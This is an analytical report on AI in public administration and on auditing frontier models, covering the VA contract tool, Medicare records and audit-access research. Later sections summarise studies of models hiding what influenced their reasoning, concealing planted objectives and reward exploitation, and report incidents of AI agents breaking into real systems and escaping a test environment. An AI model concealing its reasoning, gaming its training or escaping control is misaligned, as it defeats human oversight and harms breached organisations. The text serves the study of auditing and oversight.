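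Wrong advice can cause serious harm even when it comes without an explanation. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for food stamps. The caseworkers answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. Most also saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot, whose accuracy the researchers controlled.

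| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

The chatbot helped caseworkers on average, even when it was mediocre. But on the questions they found easiest without it, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds. They also rejected much of its correct advice. Even with a chatbot that was always right, they answered only 65 percent of the hardest questions correctly, compared with 22 percent without one. A better chatbot makes fewer mistakes for caseworkers to miss, but this result gives no reason to expect that they will catch the rest.

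Adding fluent explanations to AI advice could make people less likely to catch its errors. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports on an experiment in which evaluators screened early-stage innovations. AI recommendations alone improved their decisions. Written explanations made evaluators more likely to agree with the AI, including when it was wrong, but did not improve the quality of their decisions.

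### When people did correct the model

The most encouraging result comes from child protection, where the stakes are much higher than in most experiments. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a 17-month trial in a large Colorado county, covering 4,681 children reported as possible victims of abuse or neglect. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years.

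Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of harm, based on hospital records, fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). Teams with the score investigated different families, but not more of them overall, and did not simply pick those with the highest scores. The researchers estimate that these teams did better than the score would have done alone, which is the outcome oversight policies are meant to achieve.

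The teams managed this without any explanation of individual scores. They knew what the model predicted and which kinds of records it used, mostly the family's past contact with child protection. They also had the new report about the child, which the model did not use. They could treat a high score as information about the family's history, then ask whether the new report showed a change for the worse. This suggests that telling officials what information a model leaves out may be more useful than telling them how it weighed the information it had.

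Extra information was not enough for the apartment guessers, who could all see the number of bedrooms that the simple formula ignored. The order of events may have made a difference. The social workers read the whole report aloud before anyone looked up the score, much as participants in the third apartment experiment settled on their own price first. Working in a group may also have helped. The Colorado trial varied neither the order nor the group setting, so it cannot show how much they mattered. It also did not test whether adding explanations would have improved the results further.

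Explanations helped people object to discrimination in *Preference for Explainable AI*, an experiment that used real $10,000 loans from a private US lender. Participants acted as loan officers and saw a model's predictions of who would default. They were more likely to overrule the model when an explanation showed that it had marked down women or non-white borrowers, even though following its predictions would have brought the most profit.

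When participants' own bonuses depended on repayment, they still asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations, apparently preferring not to know what they contained. The avoidance faded when the explanations appeared to be purely financial or when the borrowers' demographic details were hidden. Staff at an agency that rewards speed or savings might therefore not open the explanations they are given, even good ones. In a second experiment, people undervalued explanations even when these complemented what they already knew and made their decisions more accurate.

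### Trust that a decision deserves

Governments also offer explanations to the public, partly to win trust. Grimmelikhuijsen's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023) tested the effects of giving access to the algorithm and of explaining the decision. Participants read about a refused visa, where officials have little discretion, or a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have more. Explanations raised trust, while access to the algorithm made less difference. Fang and colleagues repeated the study in 2025 and found that explanations again raised trust, but that access mattered too, according to the paper's entry in FORRT's replication database.

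People who cannot read code can sensibly trust an agency because its code is open, provided that a group like Civio can read it and would report problems. Trust that rises whatever the explanation contains is harder to defend. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) studied algorithms that the police use in digital services for citizens. One of its two experiments, with 1,005 participants, tested explanations that told people exactly what to do to get the result they wanted. Every kind of explanation the study tried increased trust and affected behaviour. The researchers suggest that people may be responding to the government's effort to explain itself.

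Trust in a system is warranted when people would trust it less if it were less reliable. If a vague or irrelevant explanation raises trust as much as an accurate one, the increase doesn't indicate whether the decision was right. Agencies would then have little reason to write accurate explanations, since a reassuring letter takes less effort and raises trust just as much.

This matters for accountability because courts and ombudsmen often act only when somebody complains. Deanna Amato's case helped end Robodebt because she disputed her debt. If a well-written letter had persuaded her that the calculation was fair, the debt would still have been unlawful, but she would not have taken it to court. In Bovens's terms, the agency would have given an account that discouraged the forum from asking questions.

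One reasonable argument for giving the public reasons rather than every document is that a large release can bury the few facts that matter, and officials who plan a system in public may avoid asking basic questions for fear of looking foolish. A short justification might therefore win more acceptance than full disclosure. But people can accept an illegitimate decision as legitimate, and it is easier to write a persuasive justification than to check one.

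Experiments on trust could include some wrong decisions and let participants appeal, which would directly test whether explanations help people catch errors. A good explanation would reduce appeals among people the agency had rightly refused and increase them among people it had wrongly refused. If appeals fell equally in both groups, the explanation would have made the agency's mistakes harder to discover.

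## Contract reviews at the US Department of Veterans Affairs: a language model in government

Unlike the models that Rotterdam and Amsterdam used, which produce a score, a language model produces text, so an agency can give it instructions in plain English and have it write a reason for every answer. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics. In March 2025 a programmer used a language model to pick out contracts that the VA might cancel, which the program labelled "munchable".

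The programmer, Sahil Lavingia, worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk. An executive order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and the VA said it had 76,000. Lavingia had no experience in government or health care. He used AI to help write the code and finished the first version on his second day. ProPublica obtained the code and the flagged contracts from a source and published its investigation that June.

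### How the tool worked

The program cut every contract off after 10,000 characters. ProPublica put this at about 2,500 words, though ordinary English prose of that length runs to about 1,700. The model therefore saw only the first few pages, which contain little more than summary information. Lavingia said he had to use an older OpenAI model that the VA had already contracted for. The review then had three steps:

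1. The model extracted basic facts from the excerpt, such as the vendor, the purpose and the total value, and wrote "Not found" where it could not find one.
2. The program sent the same excerpt again with a list of criteria, and the model decided whether the contract was munchable and gave a reason.
3. Lavingia put the munchable contracts at the top of a list and passed it to VA employees.

Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reprints ProPublica's analysis, including the wording of the criteria. The criteria rank contracts by their distance from the patient. Direct care, such as a bedside nurse, is exempt, and so are necessary consultants whose work the VA's own staff could not do. Contracts "multiple layers removed from veterans care" are "munchable", along with anything employees could easily take over and anything related to diversity,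 equity and inclusion. Long lists of examples include safety audits and compliance reviews as exempt, and data management and recruitment as munchable.

Some of these instructions conflict. The model was supposed to flag "healthcare technology management" but not the maintenance of critical medical equipment, even though the first is the hospital term for maintaining medical equipment. Other instructions are incomplete. The criteria do not explain what makes a consultant necessary, and the model had to judge whether a maintenance price seemed reasonable even though the criteria included no prices to compare it with.

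One passage corrects mistakes that earlier versions of the tool had made. All three corrections are instructions to flag more contracts. Lavingia thought someone at DOGE had probably complained that an earlier version was not aggressive enough.

### What reviewers found

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It valued around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or about $37 billion in total, although some were worth as little as $35,000. In some cases the model had picked an irrelevant number from the page, and in others it had received an outdated version of the contract. The correct values were available in USASpending, a public database, so finding them did not require a language model. Lavingia said VA staff later corrected these errors.

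The reasons that the model wrote exposed other mistakes.

| Contract | Part of the model's reason | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Internet service for VA offices | "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care" | The VA cannot work without an internet connection |
| Maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients | "Without evidence that it involves essential medical procedures" | The model had found none of the basic facts about the contract |
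| Checks on medical records and billing | "an administrative support function" | The instructions exempted compliance audits |

Nearly every reason included some version of the phrase "direct patient care". The model flagged more than 500 contracts as work the VA could easily do itself, but Lavingia acknowledged that a hiring freeze kept the department from adding the staff to do it.

ProPublica showed the material to half a dozen specialists in AI and government purchasing, who all considered the script flawed. Cary Coglianese, a law professor who studies governments' use of AI, said that deciding which jobs to bring in-house takes a sophisticated understanding of medical care, management and available staff. An excerpt from a contract would not provide that understanding. The examples do not show what share of the 2,000 flags was wrong. To estimate it, the VA could have asked its contracting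 staff to judge a random sample without seeing the model's answers, then compared their judgments with the model's.

### What happened to the contracts

The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, called the review a "commonsense precedent". He said that employees, including the experts responsible for each contract, reviewed it at several levels before any decision, and that the cancellations would not harm veterans' care. Lavingia also said that nobody ended a contract without human review.

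ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in developing cancer treatments. This does not prove that the flags caused the cancellations, because the VA was already cutting contracts. It had announced 585 cancellations on 5 March (*VA to terminate 585 non-mission-critical or duplicative contracts*, 2025), almost two weeks before Lavingia wrote the tool.

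Human review also gives little protection if the reviewers have too little time. Before Lavingia arrived, some employees had a few hours to defend a contract, in no more than 255 characters. On one day in February 2025, officials received 1,049 items to review in less than 11 hours, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026). Those deadlines predate the tool, but orders to justify, pause or end contracts continued until June.

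Congress struggled to find out what the VA had cancelled. Democrats on the Senate's veterans committee counted 655 cancelled contracts, dozens more than the department had listed. On 13 June 2025 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the VA's inspector general, its internal watchdog, to investigate. Government Executive's *Lawmakers demand review of VA’s AI-driven contract cuts* (2025) reported that their request covered AI's role in the decisions and whether its use had broken any rules. Seven months later, *King Continues to Seek Answers on VA’s Canceled Contracts* (2026), from King's office, described him as still pressing for complete information.

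In September 2026, the inspector general reported that the VA had generally followed the rules for ending contracts. The VA had terminated 435 of the 2,210 contract actions under review, and those 435 were worth about $1.1 billion (Mordowanec, 2026, *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year*). The department had originally reported $120.9 billion (Oliverio, 2026, *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds*).

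Bureaucracy Times traces the inflated totals to a faulty dashboard and to officials who did not know contracting terms. These officials had told Congress that a $74 million contract was worth more than $21 billion. Only 366 of the 1,667 terminations on a July 2025 list were real, and most of the others were orders that had ended normally. The VA's ordinary record-keeping could therefore produce errors as large as the language model's.

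Congress can learn from these totals how many contracts the VA ended, but not how many of those the model had flagged. Finding that out would require a log that links each flag to the person who reviewed it and the decision they made. Many VA employees told ProPublica that they could not see who had made the final decision to end a contract, and an explanation of the model would not have identified that person.

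### Readable instructions and an unreadable model

With Musk's approval, Lavingia published a version of the code on GitHub in late March 2025. VA contractors then wrote to him, hoping to protect their contracts or learn why they had lost them. DOGE dismissed him after he gave a magazine interview about his work.

Anyone could now criticise the instructions as they would a published regulation. Reviewers could find the 10,000-character limit, the undefined terms and the one-sided corrections just by reading them. Unlike BOSCO's code, though, the instructions are only part of the decision procedure. The result also depends on the model's weights, which OpenAI keeps secret and which nobody could follow even if they were published.

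When programmers fill the gaps in a policy, as Citron described, the program at least applies the same rule to everyone, and a reader can find that rule in the code. Lavingia left the model to fill the gaps separately for each contract. The model could treat a consultant as necessary in one contract and a similar consultant as superfluous in another, and the code would not record the difference.

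The contract for ceiling lifts shows the limits of what an investigator can learn by reading the code. It described the lifts as "critical safety devices for employees and patients". The model received only the first 10,000 characters of the contract, so anyone with the contract can check whether the model received that description by counting characters. If it did, the model flagged the contract despite an instruction to spare critical equipment, and the code does not explain why.

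An investigator would then have to experiment, for example by deleting the line about healthcare technology management and running the contract again. Each version needs several runs because a language model can give different answers to the same text. The investigator would also need the model used in the original review, and companies withdraw old models.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, calls for more than published instructions. According to its *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026), systems that governments use to support consequential decisions must be interpretable, explainable and auditable, and many of the most popular AI designs are not. Taken literally, this standard would rule out today's large language models for such decisions, even if an agency wrote its instructions carefully and published them.

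### Whether a model's reasons explain its answers

The model wrote a reason for every flag, but those reasons are not a record of how it produced the flags. A language model builds its text piece by piece, each time calculating what is likely to come next given everything before it. When it writes a reason after an answer, it generates text that fits the contract and the answer in the same way, with no log of its earlier calculation. LIME and SHAP have faults, but they do derive their explanations from tests of the model.

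In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found that the model Claude 3.5 Haiku incorrectly described how it had added 36 and 59. They traced its computation and found that one internal pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1.

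Reasoning models, a newer type, write out their working before they answer. This working can influence the answer, so it seems a better guide to what caused it. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once without a hint and once with one. The hints included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option, and an answer hidden in the question's formatting code or in a leaked grading script.

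If a model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, the hint had probably changed the result. The researchers then checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint, and adjusted for switches that would have happened by chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25 percent of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time. For hints that involved cheating or improper access, the rates were 20 and 29 percent. Claude's reasoning was on average longer when it left the hint out, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

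In a second test, the researchers trained models on questions where a hint pointed to a wrong answer, and rewarded them for giving that answer. The models learned to follow the hint in more than 99 percent of cases, but in five of the six set-ups they mentioned the hint less than 2 percent of the time.

However, a model can use a hint without writing anything down if the hint simply gives the answer. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the evaluation group METR made the hints harder, so that models had to reason through them to benefit. The models' written reasoning then almost always showed that they had used the hint. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Melody Guan, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that reading a model's reasoning exposed far more misbehaviour than looking only at its actions and answers, and that misbehaviour was usually easier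 to detect when the reasoning was longer.

Deliberate concealment seems to have been difficult for these models. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* (2026), by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, tested whether models could follow rules about their reasoning, such as solving a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such rules 2.7 percent of the time in its reasoning, compared with 61.9 percent in its final answer. But the Anthropic results suggest that a model can leave out an influence without trying to hide it.

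Companies have replaced most of the models in these studies, so the rates describe older models. An agency would have to repeat the test on the model it plans to use. Contract review may also resemble the easy hints more than METR's hard ones, because a model can react to a vendor's name or a familiar phrase without working anything out.

Suppose a model flagged contracts with small, unfamiliar companies more often than identical contracts with large ones. The reason given for each flag could still mention the contract's distance from patient care and be true. An auditor would discover the pattern by swapping the company names and running the contracts through the model again, much as the reporters in Rotterdam changed one trait at a time.

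The model's reasons are still worth keeping, because an official can check them against the contract. The reason it gave for flagging the ceiling lifts showed that it was guessing, and a rule to discard any flag whose reason the contract didn't support would have caught the error. This check can expose a bad flag, but even a reason that passes may not be what led the model to its answer.

### Models with published training data

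Some developers publish much more than OpenAI does. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so an agency can keep a copy and repeat a test years later. A fully open model also comes with its training code and training data, or the means to reconstruct them.

Switzerland's Apertus is one example. The federal universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from more than 1,000 languages. They removed material from websites that had asked AI crawlers to stay away, including material collected before the request. Outsiders cannot check such a claim about a closed model.

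The other is OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle. Its third generation, released in November 2025, has versions with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. Ai2 also offers OLMoTrace, a tool that finds passages in the model's answers that appear word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them.

When training data is published, an auditor can search it for a person's private details or a copyrighted book. An agency testing a model on old contracts can check whether the training data included those contracts, and perhaps news reports of their cancellation. If it did, the model may do well on the test from memory, and the result may be a poor guide to how it would handle new contracts. The developers of both models also published copies saved at intervals during training, so researchers can trace when a model developed a particular behavior.

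The training data do not explain an individual answer. OLMoTrace might find the phrase "direct patient care" in thousands of documents, but that would not show that any of them led the model to flag a contract. Even an answer with no matching passage depends on the training data, because the model's weights combine the effects of billions of documents. Testing the influence of certain documents directly means retraining the model without them and comparing the results, which is far too expensive to do for each disputed answer.

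The 2025 versions of Apertus and OLMo are far less capable than the leading closed models of late 2026, but openness by itself does not seem to be the main reason. In Ai2's results, its 32-billion-weight model performs about as well as Qwen3 32B, a Chinese model of the same size whose developer did not publish the training data. The leading closed models come from companies with far more computing power.

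Many office tasks do not need the most capable model, and the VA's tool ran on an outdated one. Apertus and the third OLMo generation can each take in about 65,000 tokens at a time, many times the length of the excerpt that Lavingia's program supplied. An agency would have to test whether they judge contracts well, and the vague criteria would cause trouble for any model.

### The Medicare records

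Reviewers could criticise the VA's tool because they had its instructions. Patients in WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), a Medicare programme that began on 1 January 2026, had no such material. Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. WISeR requires advance approval for more than a dozen procedures in six states, and six private companies use AI to help assess the requests.

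On 29 January, EFF asked the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, for the contracts, the payment terms and any tests of the software for accuracy, bias or invented facts. Agencies usually have 20 business days to respond under the Freedom of Information Act. CMS acknowledged the request but had released no records by 25 March, Healthcare Dive reported, and EFF sued that day. EFF's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026) asks the court to order disclosure.

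In September, EFF published about 1,000 pages of records obtained through the lawsuit. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes widespread delays and denials of care, as well as reports of patient harm. EFF published more records on 27 October, and *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) presents them as evidence for stronger legal limits on automated decisions by government.

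The documents on how the companies are paid are among the most useful. A company earns a share of the savings when a request does not result in a Medicare payment, but it loses its payment for the case if the patient wins on appeal. CMS says it guards against wrongful denials by linking pay to the speed and accuracy of decisions. EFF found in the programme's reporting guide that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10 percent.

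Suppose a company's pay rises in proportion to its denials and it loses the full 10 percent of that pay for poor quality. If it denies 20 percent more requests and no patient wins an appeal, it earns 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 times as much as before. The penalty outweighs the extra income only if denials rise by less than about 11 percent. Appeals would change this result only for the patients who bring them. Even full access to the companies' models would not have revealed this incentive.

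The October records also include letters that CMS sent between January and March. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the agency confronted four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials it questioned. The companies therefore had to answer to CMS, but patients and the public could not see the exchange until months later.

CMS requires a human clinician to review every denial. That safeguard depends on clinicians noticing when the software is wrong. The records include delays and denials but do not show whether the software, the staff or the programme's rules caused them. On its case page, EFF lists the agreements with all six companies among the released records, but says it is unclear whether the programme has any safeguards against bias, privacy violations or wrongful denials of care.

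## Auditing the most capable AI models: who gets access and what they find

Lavingia could publish the instructions he wrote for the VA's tool, but the model it ran on belonged to OpenAI. The few companies that build the most capable models decide which outsiders may examine them. They have mostly offered auditors query access, which lets auditors send inputs and read outputs as a customer would. Researchers disagree about how much auditors can establish this way.

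### Whether queries are enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that a rigorous audit requires more than querying a model and observing its outputs. A language model accepts so many inputs that an auditor can try only a tiny share of them and has to guess where the problems lie. Ordinary test sets tend to miss backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a specific trigger. They also miss many of the odd phrasings that get round a model's safeguards. A developer who knows the test questions can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

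Auditors with only query access also can't tell which part of a system produced a response. If the system refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may have come from the model or from a separate filter that blocked the request before it reached the model. The difference matters if someone steals the model, because the thief can run it without the filter.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) treat query access as the minimum for any audit and ask when an auditor needs more. Queries provide direct evidence of what a system does, while code and training data are harder to link to a particular behaviour. Queries also do not expose trade secrets, cost relatively little, and allow the same test to be used on models with very different designs. But Cen and Alur accept that queries cannot reveal what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice, and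 that a court may need other evidence before it can order a remedy.

One proposal for deciding what access auditors need is to treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. A lawmaker or regulator first chooses a presumption, for example that a model complies with the law, and decides how strong the evidence against it must be. As in a trial, the presumption stands if the evidence is too weak. The auditor can then work out which kinds of access could produce strong enough evidence.

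### What a run of clean tests establishes

Suppose an auditor sends a model n independent test requests and it handles all of them properly. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 clean tests, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the model fails less than once in a thousand requests. A model that receives a million such requests a day could still fail nearly 1,000 times daily. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take 3 million clean tests.

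The same arithmetic illustrates Cen and Alur's point about presumptions. An auditor who presumes that a model fails at least once in a thousand requests needs about 3,000 clean tests to reject that presumption. If the auditor instead presumes that the model is safe and runs only 100 tests, a model that fails once in a thousand requests would pass all of them about 90 percent of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰ = 0.905).

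The bound also applies only to conditions like those the auditor tested. If a model misbehaves only in very long conversations, or only when nothing suggests it is being tested, the auditor will not find that behaviour with 3,000 short test questions, or with more questions of the same kind.

### What deeper access adds

An auditor who has the model's weights can calculate how a tiny change to each part of an input would alter the output, and use this to guide the search for inputs that make the model fail. The auditor can also read the model's activations, the internal values it calculates while processing a request, or fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further. Fine-tuning can bring out dangerous abilities that safety training suppressed but did not remove.

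Auditors can use training data to trace a fault to its source, and internal documents to answer questions about the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends giving auditors incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and decision logs. Similar documents revealed what officials had known about Robodebt, which examining its software could not have shown.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much some of this access helps an audit. They trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied each network's size, its access to the internals of the audited model, and the number of queries it could make. The results differed across the three tasks they tested.

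The first task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a reasonably large auditing network, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while seeing the model's internal values reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is calculated from the model's outputs, so they already contain what the auditor needs.

In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes reported the model's answer to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. Each auditor's score was the chance that it would rate a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no predictions scored 0.50, the same as guessing, however many queries it had. Access to all the internal layers raised the average score to about 0.69. Amsterdam's journalists faced a similar risk when they had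 to rely on city officials to run their tests and report the totals.

The third task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. On average, detectors trained on 100 transcripts and one layer of internal values scored 0.92, slightly better than those trained on 3,000 transcripts alone (0.90). Detectors trained on 3,000 transcripts and one layer scored 0.98. But the training covered only one kind of lie, in which the model was instructed to deceive. With the most data and the deepest access, the detectors averaged 0.99 on that kind of lie and only 0.67 on others, and deeper access made them worse at detecting some kinds.

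Regulators could therefore base auditors' access on the question they need to answer. More queries may adequately replace access to the weights when the question is how a model treats two groups, but they are a poor substitute when the developer might be cheating. However, the first two tasks used very small models, and none of the three tested access to training data or internal documents.

### Searching for a planted objective

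A 2025 experiment tested whether deeper access helps human auditors. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the scoring used to train it, and then to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that could study its weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send queries, did not.

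This is good evidence that access can matter, but four teams are a small sample. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the result cannot show which of the two helped them succeed.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI agent to repeat the exercise thousands of times. They built 56 versions of an open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B, and gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours. One was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. They then trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model with different tools and ended each run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

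| Tool added to ordinary chat | Share of runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Many prompts in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many answers whose opening words the auditor supplies | 51.6% |
| Pushing the model's internal values towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not use the model's internals. In one case, the agent had the model write the user's messages. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies. The agent then identified the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the versions with weaker training against confession. None of the tools that examined the model's internals had helped with that behaviour.

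Tools for reading or changing internal values helped with some models, especially those that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions of it. On the models trained most strongly against confessing, these tools made the agent slightly less successful on average. When the agent pushed a model's internal values towards honesty, the model often reported faults it did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

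These results weaken the case for routinely giving auditors a model's weights, though less than they first seem to. A public chat service may not let users write the start of the model's answer or switch off the chat format, so even the best query tools can depend on the developer's cooperation. The investigator was also a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with a limited budget, and human experts might make better use of the audited model's internals. The researchers had also planted the behaviours, which may leave clearer traces than an accidental fault. Even full inspection of a model cannot always rule out hidden behaviour.

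### Security and secrecy

Companies have real reasons to restrict access. They cannot recall a model's weights once someone has copied them, and a thief could remove the safeguards. Training data may contain personal information. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that deep access could expose companies and national security to leaks, theft or sabotage. According to Goyal and colleagues, even query access lets outsiders reconstruct some of a model's characteristics, extract passages of its training data or use its answers to train a competing model.

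However, auditors do not need their own copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe an interface that lets auditors run any analysis they like on a model without being able to copy it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes separate tiers of access, partly modelled on the US Federal Reserve's rules for confidential information about banks. General auditors would read policies and personnel records on the company's ordinary systems. Technical evaluators would examine weights and security incidents in clean rooms, where nobody can connect to outside networks or export data.

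These measures are better at preventing theft than at preventing companies from keeping audit findings secret. An auditor who discovers in a clean room that a model is dangerous may still need the company's permission to publish the evidence.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic publishes reports on whether its models could cause a catastrophe. The second came out in August 2026, runs to 186 pages and covers February to July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the company had raised its estimate of misalignment risk, the risk from models pursuing aims their developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low".

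Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its argument about misalignment in eight numbered claims. The company holds, for example, that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe and pervasive misalignment it has not noticed is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from some other kinds of misalignment. It also says it could be wrong if its models recognise evaluations more often than it believes, or if their abilities change suddenly as they grow.

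The evaluation group METR read an internal version of Anthropic's Risk Report that included unpublished material. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

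Examples that appeared only in the internal version of Anthropic's report led METR's reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have had too much confidence in a safeguard that becomes more important as models improve. Reassurance based on a model's limited capabilities may also be short-lived, because the judgement has to be made again for each more capable model.

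METR described the review as relatively lightweight. It relied solely on the internal report, so the reviewers could look for gaps in Anthropic's reasoning but could not check its account against the underlying records or test the monitoring themselves. Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after receiving the company's comments but kept every conclusion.

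In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on the previous report. It agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research, but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Readers who saw only that METR agreed would have missed most of what it found.

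The underlying records can contain incidents the company has overlooked. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff came across these in August while assembling material for the auditor METR, before METR had looked at anything. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

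Anthropic has also defended its record outside the risk report. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to a critic. Amodei argues that a frontier company can raise standards across the industry by showing that the technology can be built responsibly. He lists safety measures that cost Anthropic business, concedes some mistakes and welcomes harsh criticism of companies its size. On 15 October, five days before METR's review appeared, Anthropic announced much wider access for METR.

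### More access and less published evidence

Under a new arrangement with Anthropic, six METR staff could use the company's internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that Anthropic also gave them work computers and office space, and could not veto publication of their risk analysis. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, notes that this closeness raises questions about independence. Evaluators who work inside a company learn more than outsiders do, but they rely on the company's goodwill to keep their access.

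On 5 November, METR published a high-access assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Faster research leaves less time to find faults in each new model. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said its aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

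That is a serious reason, since publishing the details could speed up the race that worries both organisations. But secrecy also affected what readers learned about the conclusion. Anthropic's public August report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

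METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public wording had given readers little reason to suspect this.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI set limits. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, METR carried out the only outside investigation. Goyal and colleagues describe the terms of that investigation, which were tighter than Anthropic's.

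| METR's investigation in 2026 | What it could examine | What the company could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach, at OpenAI (August) | Seven agreed questions, over six days, without querying the main model involved | Any non-public information |
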